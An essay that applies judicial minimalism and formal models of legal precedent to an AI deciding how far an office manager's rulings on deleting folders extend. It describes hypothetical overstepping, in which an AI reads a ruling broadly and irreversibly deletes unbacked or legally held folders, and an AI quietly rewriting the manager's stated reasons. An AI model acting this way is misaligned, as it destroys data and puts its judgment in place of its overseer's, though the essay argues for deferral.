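# Judicial minimalism as a policy for how far an AI extends a human ruling

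## What is judicial minimalism, and what would it ask of an AI that reuses rulings?

Judicial minimalism is the theory that a court should settle the dispute in front of it and leave as much else as possible undecided. Cass Sunstein, an American scholar of constitutional law, gave the theory its best-known statement in his 1999 book *One Case at a Time*, and lawyers often name Sandra Day O'Connor, a former justice of the United States Supreme Court, as the judge who practised it most steadily. The theory could also guide an AI system that refers questions of value to a person, instead of answering them alone, and keeps the answers. Each time a similar question comes up, the system has to decide whether an old answer covers the new case or whether to ask again. A minimalist policy would have it treat each old answer as settling little beyond the case that prompted it.

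Suppose an AI keeps a small firm's files in order. On Monday it asks the office manager whether it may delete the folder of a finished project. Nobody has opened the folder for three years, the manager's own team made it, and the firm's backup archive holds a copy. She says yes. On Tuesday the AI finds the folder of another finished project. Nobody has opened this one for two years, but a different team made it and the archive holds no copy. Does the manager's permission cover this folder too?

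The manager's yes is a *ruling*: a decision by a human on one concrete case, which the AI may later reuse. She is the *overseer*, the person or body that gives the AI its rulings. The *reach* of a ruling is the set of later cases that someone takes it to settle. On a *narrow reading*, Monday's yes settles only cases that match Monday's closely, and Tuesday's folder, with its different owner and its missing copy, falls outside. On a *broad reading* the yes stands for a general rule, perhaps that the AI may delete the folder of any finished project once nobody has opened it for a couple of years, and it settles every case under that rule. (Sunstein's word is "wide".)

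An AI that reads a ruling narrowly still has to decide what to do with Tuesday's folder. The minimalist answer is *deferral*, which means asking the manager about the new case instead of applying the earlier ruling. Deferral is a separate step from narrow reading, and it is easy to forget. After a narrow reading, the AI knows only that it has no answer yet. If it then followed its own guess, it would be no more restrained than an AI that had read the ruling broadly.

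Lawyers have a related term, the *holding*, for the rule in a decided case that later courts must apply. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay that treats AI models as closely akin to judges, Caputo (2026) contrasts the holding with the facts of the case, which illustrate the rule, and warns that the two are hard to separate. He starts from an old dictionary definition of a precedent as an earlier case that people may take "as an example or rule" for later ones. Most of the dispute over how far a ruling reaches is about which of these it is. A narrow reader treats Monday's yes as an example, while a broad reader treats it as a rule. Because the manager said only "yes", she supplied no holding, and a broad reader has to construct one for her.

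Sunstein wrote about courts. The steps from his arguments to the office AI are inferences, and some of them hold up better than others.

### Narrow and wide, shallow and deep

Sunstein (2008), in *Beyond Judicial Minimalism*, says that minimalists want rulings that are narrow, governing only the circumstances of the particular case, and shallow, not committing the judges to a deep theory of the legal provision at issue. Shallowness is associated with what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a modest explanation of it without agreeing on the underlying principles. For example, two judges can sign the same short opinion protecting a pamphlet, though one may want to protect it because she cares about democracy and the other because he cares about personal freedom.

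The two properties come apart. A court can hold that the state may never segregate people by race, in any public institution, and give no account of what equality is. That ruling is shallow and wide. A court can also protect one protester on the strength of a complete theory of free speech and then confine the result to her case, which makes the ruling deep and narrow. The office manager could have answered Monday's question in any of four ways:

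| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | "Yes, delete that one." | "Yes, delete that one. We keep records only while a client could still bring a claim. Ask me about the others." |
| **Wide** | "Delete any project folder that nobody has opened for two years." | "We keep records only while a client could still bring a claim. Delete everything past that point." |

How often the AI must ask depends on whether a ruling is narrow or wide. Depth matters less directly. A manager who mentions clients' claims has told the AI which facts about a folder she cares about, and that is useful on Tuesday even if she confined her answer to Monday. Most everyday answers are shallow, because people don't usually explain their theory of record-keeping to clear one folder, but that doesn't make them narrow. A bare "yes" doesn't specify how far it applies, so the AI has to decide.

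*Reckless Caution*, the philosopher Tara Smith's 2010 attack on minimalism, lists *Caperton v. Massey* (2009) among its examples of narrow rulings. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a West Virginia judge should have stepped aside from a case involving a company whose chief executive had spent about three million dollars of his own money to help elect him. The majority declined to say how much spending would be too much in general. Chief Justice John Roberts, who usually champions narrow decisions, dissented and listed some forty questions that lower courts would now have to answer with little help, including how much money is too much, how long the suspicion of bias lasts, and whether it matters if the spender is a group or one person. By Tuesday morning, the office AI faces similar questions about what counts as old, whether it matters whose folder it is, and whether the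 backup matters.

### Why leave so much open?

Sunstein distinguishes two kinds of cost. *Decision costs* are the time, effort and delay involved in reaching decisions. *Error costs* are the harm done by wrong decisions, which depends on how many errors there are and how large each one is. Narrow and shallow rulings can lower both. A court that settles only one case has less to work out, and any mistake it makes is more limited. In the office, a deferral takes a minute of the manager's morning. The main error to avoid is a *misapplication*, where the AI applies her ruling to a case that she would have decided differently, and this may result in the permanent loss of a file.

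Courts with many members have a further reason to keep rulings small. Nine justices who would never agree on a principle can often agree on a result if the opinion says little else. Roberts has pressed this point throughout his tenure. In *Minimalism and Its Limits*, the text of a lecture she gave as a federal judge in 2014, Sykes (2026) notes that he was explicit from his start as chief justice in 2005 about wanting more consensus on the Court. Smith quotes him as reasoning that the more widely the justices agree, the more likely they are to have decided on the narrowest possible grounds.

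The argument from agreement doesn't apply to a single office manager, who has nobody to agree with, but it does apply when the overseer is a board, an ethics committee or a sample of the public. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a paper on aligning AI with people whose values differ, makes the same point about AI, that concrete cases let people converge on what a rule means in practice while they still disagree about values. Suppose five board members vote to delete Monday's folder, two because storage costs money and three because old client data are a liability. They agree on the deletion but not on a single rule that justifies it. An AI that read the vote broadly would credit the board with a rule that some members never accepted and might reject if they saw it written down. The argument from agreement therefore also bears on how an AI should read a collective overseer's rulings.

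Missing information is another reason to rule narrowly. Judges see one set of facts at a time, so a rule for all later cases relies on guesses about facts nobody has shown them. The manager is in almost the same position. She looked at a folder that had a copy in the archive, and she may not have thought about copies at all because Monday's decision didn't require it. Her approval is good evidence of what she thinks about folders with a backup and poor evidence about the rest. But while a court that writes a wide rule has to guess at future cases, the AI reading the ruling on Tuesday can see Tuesday's folder. It doesn't know the manager's reasons, so some of the missing information is now about her motives rather than the facts. Whether she or the AI is better placed to fill that gap depends on who decides how far the ruling extends.

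Sunstein also worries about rules that "embarrass the future". Justice Felix Frankfurter had the same worry in 1952, when he wrote that the Court should avoid "putting fetters upon the future by needless pronouncements today". In *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) interprets O'Connor's whole practice as reflecting a belief that judges in hard cases at the frontiers of constitutional law do best to avoid firm rules they might come to regret.

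The worry suits a court that must respect its own precedents and is slow to drop a bad rule. The manager can withdraw her ruling in a sentence, but if the AI has read Monday's yes broadly and deleted sixty folders overnight, withdrawing it won't bring back the ones without a copy. So for an AI, the force of this reason depends mainly on whether people can undo what the AI did under the ruling, and much less on how hard the ruling is to change.

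The remaining reason is democratic. American federal judges are not elected, and a narrow ruling leaves legislators and voters free to keep debating the issue. Even in the article where he criticises O'Connor, Sunstein grants that narrow rulings are sometimes preferable, in large part because they leave flexibility to officials who answer to the public. Reusing old rulings from a project is not a democratic matter, but the underlying idea, that a decision should stay with whoever has the better claim to make it, fits the AI well, and arguably better than it fits the courts. In *A Theory in Search of a Court, and Itself*, the law professor Neil Siegel (2005) gave one part of his critique of minimalism the heading "Leaving Things to the Courts, Not the Country". The complaint is fair, since another court often settles what the first left open. An AI that defers avoids this problem because it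 returns the open question to the person whose decision it is.

### When Sunstein wants a wide ruling

Sunstein still argued against a general preference for narrow rulings in his 2006 and 2008 articles, mainly because of who bears the burdens those rulings create.

When a court declines to state a rule, it saves itself some work but leaves that work to others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the justices would need a hundred extra hours to work out a rule, and that without one a thousand trial judges each spend two hours on the same question. The justices save a hundred hours, but the legal system overall loses nineteen hundred. Sunstein makes the general point that small steps sometimes increase the total burden of making decisions. That burden grows with how often the question comes up, and an AI that tidies files faces the folder question every day.

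He also gives weight to predictability. People need to know where they stand before they act, and they can learn little from a ruling tied to the particular facts of one case. Justice Antonin Scalia opposed minimalism on this ground. The Los Angeles Times' *The minimalist* summarises his view that broad rulings give the clearest signals to lower courts, possible litigants and the nation, while going one case at a time leaves far too much doubt. In the office, the staff need the signal, because a team that cannot tell which of its old folders will be kept starts making private copies of everything. The uncertainty is less of a problem for the AI, which can usually leave a folder alone until someone replies.

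Experience also weakens the case for narrowness, which rests largely on ignorance. On Monday the manager had ruled on one folder, but by the spring she may have ruled on eighty, with and without backups, from every team in the building. An AI that still treated each ruling as an isolated event would be ignoring most of what she had taught it.

The last limit Sunstein describes is that narrow rulings can produce large errors, especially, he argues, when they shift the burden of deciding to fallible people. His running example in the 2006 article is affirmative action. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school, which weighed each applicant individually, and struck down the undergraduate college's scheme, which gave out a fixed number of points. O'Connor supported both results. Sunstein objects that her preference for judging each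 case individually became a constitutional mandate on admissions offices, one he finds hard to defend in principle. Thousands of officials now had to make individual judgments, which they might do badly.

How this limit applies to an AI depends on what the AI does after it reads a ruling narrowly. If it decides what to do with Tuesday's folder itself, the burden of deciding has shifted to a fallible AI, and Sunstein's objection applies fully. If it defers, the manager decides again, and she is about as reliable on Tuesday as she was on Monday, at least while the questions are few enough for her to read properly.

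*Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) is one of Sunstein's two examples of justified width. For some thirty years before it, courts judged a confession by asking whether the suspect had given it voluntarily. They considered all the circumstances, including how long the questioning lasted, how old the suspect was, and whether the police had made threats or promises. *Miranda* kept that test and added a rule that police must warn suspects in custody, before questioning them, of the right to remain silent and the right to a lawyer. All of Sunstein's considerations favour width here. Interrogations happen every day, and officers need to know beforehand what the law requires. The courts had decades of confession cases to learn from, and the old test left much to local police and trial judges, on whom the justices had good reason not to rely.

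The office version of *Miranda* shows that a wide ruling need not be reckless. The manager, tired of questions, might tell the AI that before it deletes any folder, it must confirm that the archive holds a copy and write to the team that made the folder, and that it can delete the folder if nobody objects within a week. This rule covers every folder in the firm and deals with the two facts that made Tuesday's case doubtful.

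The Supreme Court had been trying to define obscenity since 1957 when it decided *Miller v. California* (1973). Justice Potter Stewart had written in 1964, "I know it when I see it", and for years the justices reviewed books and films more or less one at a time. *Miller* replaced this case-by-case review with a general test. Roughly, a work is obscene if an average person, by community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The main argument for a general test here is the one from experience. After sixteen years, the justices were unlikely to learn much from one more film, and publishers and prosecutors still could not tell in advance what the law allowed.

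*Miller* also helps separate a ruling's width from the choice between rules and standards, which Sunstein's own framing makes easy to confuse. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In 2006 Sunstein treated minimalism as a belief that standards are better than rules. In 2008 he called the two debates closely related, with some important differences. The *Miller* test shows one difference, which is that a standard can be wide. The test governs every obscenity case in the country, but phrases like "patently offensive" and "serious value" leave plenty to judgment. "Delete whatever the firm no longer needs" is the same sort of instruction. It plainly covers Tuesday's folder but doesn't settle whether the AI should delete it.

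Sunstein concludes that the choice between narrow and wide rulings must be made case by case, because no rule or presumption can settle it. Narrow rulings are less burdensome in some settings and more burdensome in others, and a standing preference for them is no more defensible than a standing preference for rules.

That conclusion is the hardest part of his work to apply to an AI. The legal system already trusts judges to inquire afresh each time. An AI that worked out from scratch, folder by folder, how far each ruling reaches would be relying on the same judgment that it asks the manager questions to supplement. Sunstein's concern about fallible decision-makers is therefore a reason to give the AI a fixed default, even if judges should have none. He did not draw that inference himself, and it leaves open what the default should be and which tests should override it.

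### Two critics

Siegel proposed what he called a relatively falsifiable definition of minimalism, under which a decision is minimalist when the judges had a broader and deeper ground reasonably available but chose the narrowest and shallowest one. He applied it to a dozen decisions from the Supreme Court's 2003 term, including *Hamdi*, on the detention of an American citizen as an enemy combatant, and *Blakely*, on criminal sentencing. He concluded that the Court, despite its reputation for minimalism, had not decided cases this way. He added that minimalism would be unattractive even if the justices did practise it, because narrow rulings keep the Court from fulfilling its role as guide and guardian.

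In *Testing Minimalism*, Sunstein (2005) replied that the objections were instructive but that the disagreement was "smaller (more minimal!) than it appears". His article the next year supports that claim on one point, because in it he argued that narrow rulings can burden other people and multiply errors. This is close to what Siegel had alleged under the heading "Multiplying Decision and Error Costs".

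Siegel's definition is more useful for an AI than it ever was for the Court, because an auditor can check whether the AI meets it. The auditor finds each time the AI acted on an old ruling and asks whether the new case differed in a way that made deferral a reasonable alternative. If it did and the AI went ahead, the AI did not read the ruling narrowly. Describing the product as minimalist doesn't change that, just as the Rehnquist Court's reputation for minimalism didn't prove that its rulings were narrow.

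Smith goes further than Siegel. She thinks minimalism is incoherent and that better practice could not fix it. She argues that an instruction to minimise means nothing until someone says what to minimise and why. Minimalists variously name the size of steps, the pace of change, the grounds of a decision, its effects, disagreement among the justices, and distance from the past. These aims can conflict. A ruling on a very narrow ground, such as a new reading of a few words in the Constitution, can upend practices across the country. Respect for precedent reduces the influence of current judges only by increasing that of past judges. On Sunstein's account, even *Brown v. Board of Education*, the sweeping 1954 decision against segregated schools, was minimalist in one respect, because it came at the end of a long line of precedents.

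Smith objects just as strongly to minimalism's exceptions. Sunstein says that no sensible person would embrace minimalism at all times and places. Smith replies that, if so, judges are deciding cases by good sense and attaching the label "minimalism" afterwards.

Much of this does not apply to an AI that reuses rulings. Its policy minimises only the set of later cases that the AI takes a ruling to settle, and it doesn't have to satisfy a divided bench or keep a nation's law stable. The puzzle about whose influence shrinks also has a tolerable answer. The AI has less influence of its own when it reads the manager's ruling narrowly and asks her about cases it leaves open. A broad reading looks modest because the AI seems only to carry out her decision, but the AI is applying a rule that it wrote in her name.

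Two of her points still apply to an AI. One concerns the argument from humility, which Smith says supports something other than minimalism. If judges may be mistaken, they have a reason to move slowly towards a goal, but that does not tell them what the law is. Likewise, the AI might correctly conclude that the manager's yes covered folders like Tuesday's, and still ask her first because the deletion is permanent. The permanence is a reason to defer to her, but it is not evidence that she meant her answer narrowly. A designer who confuses the two will end up with an AI that misunderstands its overseer while trying to be careful.

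Her other surviving point is that "narrow" is a relative term that can be measured along different dimensions. Minimalists want rulings that are narrow in the respects that matter, not rulings that expire within a day or bind only the two parties in court, and Smith asks where that list of respects comes from. Caputo reports that Sunstein grants that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so anyone who reasons by analogy needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences, which analogy cannot provide. Sunstein replied that people's settled judgments about particular cases come first, and that low-level principles develop as those judgments accumulate and someone makes them coherent. In later work he conceded that this does not fully solve the problem and that some theory is necessary.

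This reply works better for a court with two centuries of cases than for the office AI, which is on its second day and has one ruling. Tuesday's folder, like Monday's, belongs to a finished project and holds files untouched for years. But its archive copy is missing, and it has a different team, name, size and day of the week. An AI told only to read rulings narrowly has no more reason to stop over the missing copy than over the day of the week.

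## What exactly does one ruling settle on a narrow reading and on a broad one?

Someone must tell an AI which facts about a folder matter before it can stop over a missing copy but ignore the day of the week. Philosophers and computer scientists who model legal precedent start by listing such facts, which they call *factors*. Each factor counts for or against one outcome. The list makes "narrow" and "broad" precise enough to quantify.

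Much of this work follows John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland and the author of *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). His approach grew out of a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, who argued in *Do precedents create rules?* that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) gives the resulting definition, in which a decided case has three parts, written ⟨X, R, s⟩. X is the set of factors present in the case, and s is the outcome. R is the reason the court gave, and it can include only factors that were present and favoured s.

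For the office AI, suppose the list has eight entries, all of them about folders from finished projects:

| For deletion | Against deletion |
|---|---|
| *Backed up*: the archive holds a copy | *Client letters*: it contains a client's correspondence |
| *Unopened*: nobody has opened it for two years | *Legal hold*: a lawsuit obliges the firm to preserve it |
| *Own team*: the manager's team made it | *Linked*: another project uses its files |
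| *Claims expired*: no client can still sue over the project | *Wanted*: a colleague has asked to keep it |

Each factor is either present or absent, so the list can describe 2⁸ = 256 different folders. Monday's folder had three factors for deletion: backed up, unopened and own team. Suppose it also contained client letters, a factor against deletion, and that the manager said "Yes, it's backed up" instead of just "yes". Then X has four members, R has one, and s is deletion.

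### Three readings of the same yes

The narrowest reading, the *result model*, is based only on the facts and the outcome, not on the reason she gave. Monday's ruling settles a new case only if the new folder has every factor for deletion that Monday's had, and no factor against deletion that Monday's lacked. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. If she was willing to delete Monday's folder, she should be at least as willing to delete one with at least as much in favour and no more against.

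The factors backed up, unopened and own team must all be present. Claims expired may be present or absent. Client letters may also be present or absent, because she deleted Monday's folder in spite of them. The other three factors against deletion must be absent. Two factors can therefore vary, so the ruling settles 2 × 2 = 4 cases.

Under the *reason model*, the new folder needs only the factors in her stated reason, and again it must have no factor against deletion that Monday's folder lacked. The backed-up factor must be present, but the other three factors for deletion may each be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Client letters may be present or absent as before, so the total is 8 × 2 = 16.

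Under the reason model, her decision still doesn't settle cases with new factors against deletion. She deleted the folder because it had a copy, which ranked *backed up* above *client letters*, and later decisions must be consistent with that ranking. She did not rank *backed up* against *legal hold*, because that question did not come up on Monday.

On the *strict rule model*, the ruling becomes "if a folder is backed up, delete it", and it binds regardless of the other seven factors. It therefore settles 2⁷ = 128 cases, half of the 256 the list can describe.

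| Reading | What the new folder must have | New factors against deletion | Cases settled, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | Backed up, unopened, own team | None allowed | 4 |
| Reason model | Backed up | None allowed | 16 |
| Strict rule model | Backed up | Any allowed | 128 |

In Sunstein's terms, the result model is the narrow reading, the strict rule model is the wide one, and the reason model falls between them. This matching is an inference, since Sunstein did not count factors.

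Suppose on Wednesday the AI finds a folder exactly like Monday's, except that a client has sued and the firm must preserve the original files even if a copy exists. Under the strict rule model, the AI deletes the folder because it is backed up, which is a misapplication and possibly an offence. Under the other two models, *legal hold* is a new factor against deletion, so the ruling does not settle what to do with the folder and the AI can ask. The strict rule model settles 112 cases that the reason model leaves open, and each contains at least one factor against deletion that the manager had not weighed.

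Tuesday's folder has no copy. Its only factor is *unopened*, so none of the three readings settles whether to delete it. But suppose the manager had said on Monday, "Yes, nobody's opened it for years," which is just as true and which a busy person might as easily have said. The AI would then delete Tuesday's folder under both the reason model and the strict rule model, and the only copy of its files would be lost. The result model would still leave the question open, because it requires the backup whether or not she mentioned it.

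The reason model therefore depends on the overseer to mention the factor that mattered most to her. A judge writes an opinion knowing that other courts will rely on its wording, but an office manager answering a pop-up doesn't expect her words to be used that way. If she answers only "yes", an AI that reads her ruling more broadly than the result model does has seven possible reasons to choose from: any one of Monday's three factors for deletion, any pair of them, or all three.

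The calculation also shows that a ruling on a hard case settles more later cases than a ruling on an easy one. On the result and reason models, each factor against deletion in the ruled case doubles the number of later cases the ruling settles. If Monday's folder had also been linked to another project and she had still said yes, the totals would have been 8 and 32 instead of 4 and 16. A designer who wants useful rulings from a few questions would do better to ask about contested folders.

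These totals count descriptions, not folders. Four descriptions may cover most of the AI's work if nearly every old folder in the firm looks like Monday's, but even 128 may not be enough if the folders vary widely.

### Why anyone would prefer the strict rule

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin are among the legal theorists who defend the strict rule model. The *Introduction* to Horty's book illustrates the model with a household example. Jo lets her daughter Emma stay up to watch television because Emma is now nine. The next night Emma's brother Max, who is twelve but hasn't done his homework, asks their father Jack if he can stay up too. Under the strict rule model, which Horty calls the "serious" rule model, Max can stay up, because Jo's decision introduced the rule that children aged nine or older can do so.

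Horty reports that most legal theorists would let Jack distinguish the two cases, that is, decline to apply the earlier ruling because the new case differs in a relevant way. Jack does this by adding an exception for unfinished homework. But if later decision-makers can amend a rule whenever they dislike the outcome, it is hard to see how the rule constrains them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz answered with two conditions. The amendment may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of every earlier case in which someone relied on the rule. Jack could not switch to "girls can stay up", because that would allow a seven-year-old girl to stay up, and Jo's rule didn't cover her. He could not require a finished dinner either, because Emma hadn't finished hers.

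Horty shows that this *standard model* permits exactly the same decisions as the reason model. For the office AI, the reason model therefore amounts to a rule with an exception: delete whatever is backed up unless some new factor counts against deleting it.

For an AI, the best argument for the strict rule comes from legal practice. Broughton argues in *Vertical precedents in formal models of precedential constraint* that an American court has roughly the freedom of the standard model with its own earlier decisions, but is bound by something closer to the strict rule when the precedent comes from a superior court. It must then follow the rule even if it is convinced that the result is unjust. An AI is plainly the manager's subordinate, so by analogy it should apply "backed up, so delete" to the folder under legal hold and leave the correction to her.

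The analogy with lower courts fails because a trial judge who distinguishes a Supreme Court precedent goes on to decide the case, often against the side the precedent favoured. The strict rule stops judges from replacing their superiors' judgment with their own. An AI that distinguishes a ruling and then defers does not replace anyone's judgment. It can also ask the manager about the new folder, whereas a trial judge can seldom ask the Supreme Court a question and wait for the answer. The argument for a strict rule is strong only against an AI that distinguishes a ruling and then acts on its own view.

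*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats a set of precedents as a classifier with three possible outputs: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, or the outcome is undetermined. When the outcome is undetermined, a judge may develop the law either way, but in the office it can mean that the AI defers and asks the manager.

### Can the AI shrink a reason it was given?

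Mullins studies another way to avoid following a precedent, in which a court reinterprets the earlier decision so that it depends on facts the first court never mentioned. In his example, a court rules that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry her dog, and the court's stated reason is that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash. A later case involves a passenger with an unleashed assistance dog. On the reason model she should win, but a court that doesn't want that outcome can say that the first ruling applied only to assistance dogs on leashes.

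The office AI will face the same temptation. Suppose it finds a backed-up folder that someone opened yesterday, and none of the factors against deletion are present. Under the reason model, the AI should delete it. The folder lacks the factor *unopened*, but the manager's reason did not mention that factor, and lacking a factor in favour of deletion is not the same as having a new factor against it. A sensible assistant would still hesitate, and the AI could justify stopping by rereading Monday's reason as "backed up *and* unopened".

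Each factor that a rereading adds to the reason halves the number of cases Monday's ruling settles, from 16 with one factor to 8 with two and 4 with all three, the same number as under the result model. Mullins proves in general that if nothing limits this kind of rereading, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the words of the earlier decision no longer constrain anyone.

Designers have to decide factor by factor whether a factor's absence should count for the other side, so that "not unopened", for example, would count against deletion. Mullins gives two reasons for caution about treating absences this way. First, an AI that doesn't know when someone last opened a folder would have to assume that the factor "unopened" is absent. Second, some absences are neutral. In a trade-secrets dispute, paying a bribe counts against a company, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count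 in its favour. In the office, "someone opened it this month" should probably be listed as a separate factor against deletion.

Mullins concludes that rereading is a limited form of overruling and differs in kind from distinguishing. Distinguishing relies on a fact the first court never considered, so it respects that court's authority, which extended only to the facts before it. Rereading takes away part of what the court decided. The distinction seems right for an AI too, though the stakes are lower if the AI always asks afterwards. An AI that quietly adds conditions to the manager's reason will ask her about folders she believes she has dealt with. It should at least tell her about the added conditions, because she may have meant exactly what she said.

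### How many rulings would cover everything?

If one ruling settles 4 of 256 cases, an overseer might wonder whether the narrow reading can ever cover a whole field. Trade-secret law, where researchers have used factors for decades, offers some evidence.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, uses 26 factors from an earlier system called CATO, thirteen for each side. They can describe 2²⁶ cases, or about 67 million. On the result model, a single precedent covers almost none of them. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), the plaintiff won a dispute over his recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Bench-Capon's analysis gives the case three factors for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. By the method used above, it settles 2¹⁰ × 2² = 4,096 descriptions, about one in 16,000, so a lawyer who dislikes the precedent will nearly always find a difference.

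Bench-Capon's remedy is to divide each case into *issues*. To win, a plaintiff has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Whether it was a trade secret depends on whether it was valuable and whether the owner kept it secret, and so on down a tree of smaller questions. A precedent then counts as a set of answers to these questions, and a lawyer can use one answer without matching the rest of the case. No question in his tree has more than five inputs, so he concludes that none needs more than 2⁵ = 32 precedents and that fewer than 150 would settle the whole tree, even on the result model.

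The claim holds up when checked. His tree has sixteen questions, of which one has five inputs, four have four, three have three and eight have two. If every combination of inputs needs its own precedent, the total is 32 + 64 + 24 + 32 = 152, slightly over his figure. Bench-Capon removes one combination because an owner cannot restrict disclosures to outsiders without having made any. Four more are impossible because the owner would have both taken security measures and taken none, which leaves 147. His figure is, if anything, too high, because one precedent can answer several questions at once, and seven of the sixteen questions take their logic straight from the *Restatement of Torts*, an authoritative summary of American law, so no court needs to work them out.

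It is still a minimum, because it assumes that each useful combination comes up exactly when someone needs it. In real disputes, the common combinations recur and the rare ones almost never come up, so a court or an overseer could give thousands of rulings and still leave gaps.

The office list can be split in the same way into two questions. The first, whether anyone would miss the files, depends on *backed up*, *unopened*, *linked* and *wanted*. The second, whether the manager is free to delete them, depends on the other four factors. Each question has 16 combinations of factors, and the two answers can combine in 4 ways, so at most 36 rulings are needed instead of 256.

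This saving has two drawbacks. First, if deletion requires a favourable answer to both questions, a very strong answer to one cannot make up for a weak answer to the other. The firm wants this for legal holds, but it may not suit other decisions. Bench-Capon notes that some questions, especially in a young body of law, call for weighing factors against each other instead of applying a fixed rule. Second, the overseer has to answer each question separately, because the AI cannot learn from "Yes, delete it" which factor outweighed which on either one.

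*Mason* shows why the stated reason still matters after the split. The distillery argued that others could easily copy the recipe, but the court held that this did not by itself prevent the recipe from being a secret. The recipe was also unique, though the court did not mention this when it addressed copying. A later plaintiff who had guarded a secret but whose product was *not* unique could rely on *Mason* under the reason model but not under the result model. The reason model allows this because the court ranked security measures above ease of copying without relying on uniqueness.

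### Teaching norms case by case

In a 2022 paper, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed using the reason model to give machines their norms. Canavotto's 2023 talk abstract, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes how a body of norms can grow in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Among published proposals, this one comes closest to an AI that collects rulings and reuses them.

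The fullest description of Canavotto and Horty's proposal is in a Vienna master's thesis, *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke 2024). Thölke explains that people can inspect norms that experts write by hand, but writing them this way is impractical for large bodies of norms. A machine-learning system can pick up norms from data at scale, but nobody can see what it has learned. Canavotto and Horty aim for a system that scales and can still be inspected. It would gather cases, by observing people or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents, store each case in a logical form, and use precedent to work out which decisions the stored cases require in new situations. They illustrate the proposal with a robot that looks after children and a procedure for choosing between possible recipients of a donor organ.

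In the robot's case, a parent who lets a child stay up one evening supplies one ranking of reasons, and a parent who refuses a snack the next day supplies another. Nobody has to write a complete code of child care in advance. Parents can also check any stored decision much more easily than an abstract rule.

Thölke describes a design but reports no trial in a real home. The design also has a gap. The robot can use the reason model to work out which decisions the rulings require, but where they require none, the instruction to ask a parent has to come from outside the logic. WWTF, a research funder in Vienna, lists a follow-on project by Horty, Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can use and explain.

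*The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) also shows that the level at which an overseer explains a decision can change what that decision settles. It returns to Emma and Max, who now want ice cream. Emma folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she threw toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo says yes, explaining that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, and that this outweighs her misbehaviour at school. Later Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack.

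On a flat list of factors, Emma and Max have nothing in common. She folded clothes and he made a bed, so the ruling on her case doesn't decide his. In the more general terms Jo used, both children behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack has to say yes. A ruling explained in general terms can apply to cases that share none of the original facts.

Bench-Capon objects that in trade-secret law, the engineers who built the models invented these middle-level concepts, and that judges would not acknowledge them. Canavotto and Horty don't dispute this for trade secrets, but they want an account of normative reasoning in general, and Jo did use the words "behaved at home". Whether the person ruling used the concept could decide how far an AI may extend the ruling. If the manager says a folder is "recoverable", the AI has some licence to apply her ruling to any recoverable folder. But if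 a designer invented that category and placed *backed up* under it, the same extension rests on a concept she never used.

### When rulings clash

The standard versions of these models assume the stored rulings are consistent. Thölke points out that this is unlikely even in law, and less likely for a robot that collects decisions from parents in several families.

How often rulings clash depends partly on how broadly the AI reads them. Suppose the firm's lawyer looks at a folder that has no backup and says, "No, keep it, it's under a legal hold." On the strict rule model, her ruling settles the 128 cases with a legal hold, and the manager's settles the 128 cases with a backup. The two sets overlap in 64 cases, and in each of these the AI has one order to delete and another to keep. Yet the manager and the lawyer don't disagree, because neither has said what to do with a folder that has both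 a backup and a legal hold. On the reason model, the rulings don't clash, because neither binds the AI when a folder also has the factor its author never considered.

A clash on the result model is more serious, because it shows that people have decided inconsistently. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example from trade secrets. In the first case, a company wins because it had protected its secret, even though it had also told outsiders and anyone could reverse-engineer the product. In the second, another company loses even though its case is stronger. It had also protected its secret, the defendant had deceived it, and the only factor against it was that the product could be reverse-engineered. A third company with all four factors should win under the first case, because it was also deceived, but lose under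 the second, because it had also told outsiders.

Courts break such ties by following the higher court's more recent decision. An earlier paper by the same group, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), also excludes decisions overruled by a court with the power to do so, and decisions made *per incuriam* (in ignorance of a binding precedent). Both ideas work well in a firm. If the manager changes her mind, her later ruling should replace the earlier one, and if she approved a deletion without knowing about the lawyer's ruling, the AI should not treat her approval as a precedent.

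The tie-breakers help less when the overseers are equals. No family ranks above another, and if the latest ruling always wins, whoever answered most recently controls the robot. Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* generalises the reason model so that it still gives sensible constraints when some precedents conflict. One disagreement then doesn't make the whole collection useless, but the AI still needs a person to settle who was right about the disputed case.

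### Facts missing from the list

All these calculations begin after someone has chosen the factors and labelled the case, a step the models do not cover. Broughton acknowledges that events that end up in court "do not come pre-tagged with useful legal concepts", and that lawyers often avoid an unwelcome precedent by describing the events differently.

The omission matters most for the narrow reading, which is attractive because the AI stops when it meets unfamiliar facts. Suppose the designer forgot to include *legal hold*. The AI then can't distinguish Wednesday's folder from Monday's. Both are backed up and unopened, the manager's team made both, and both contain client letters, so the AI deletes Wednesday's folder even on the result model.

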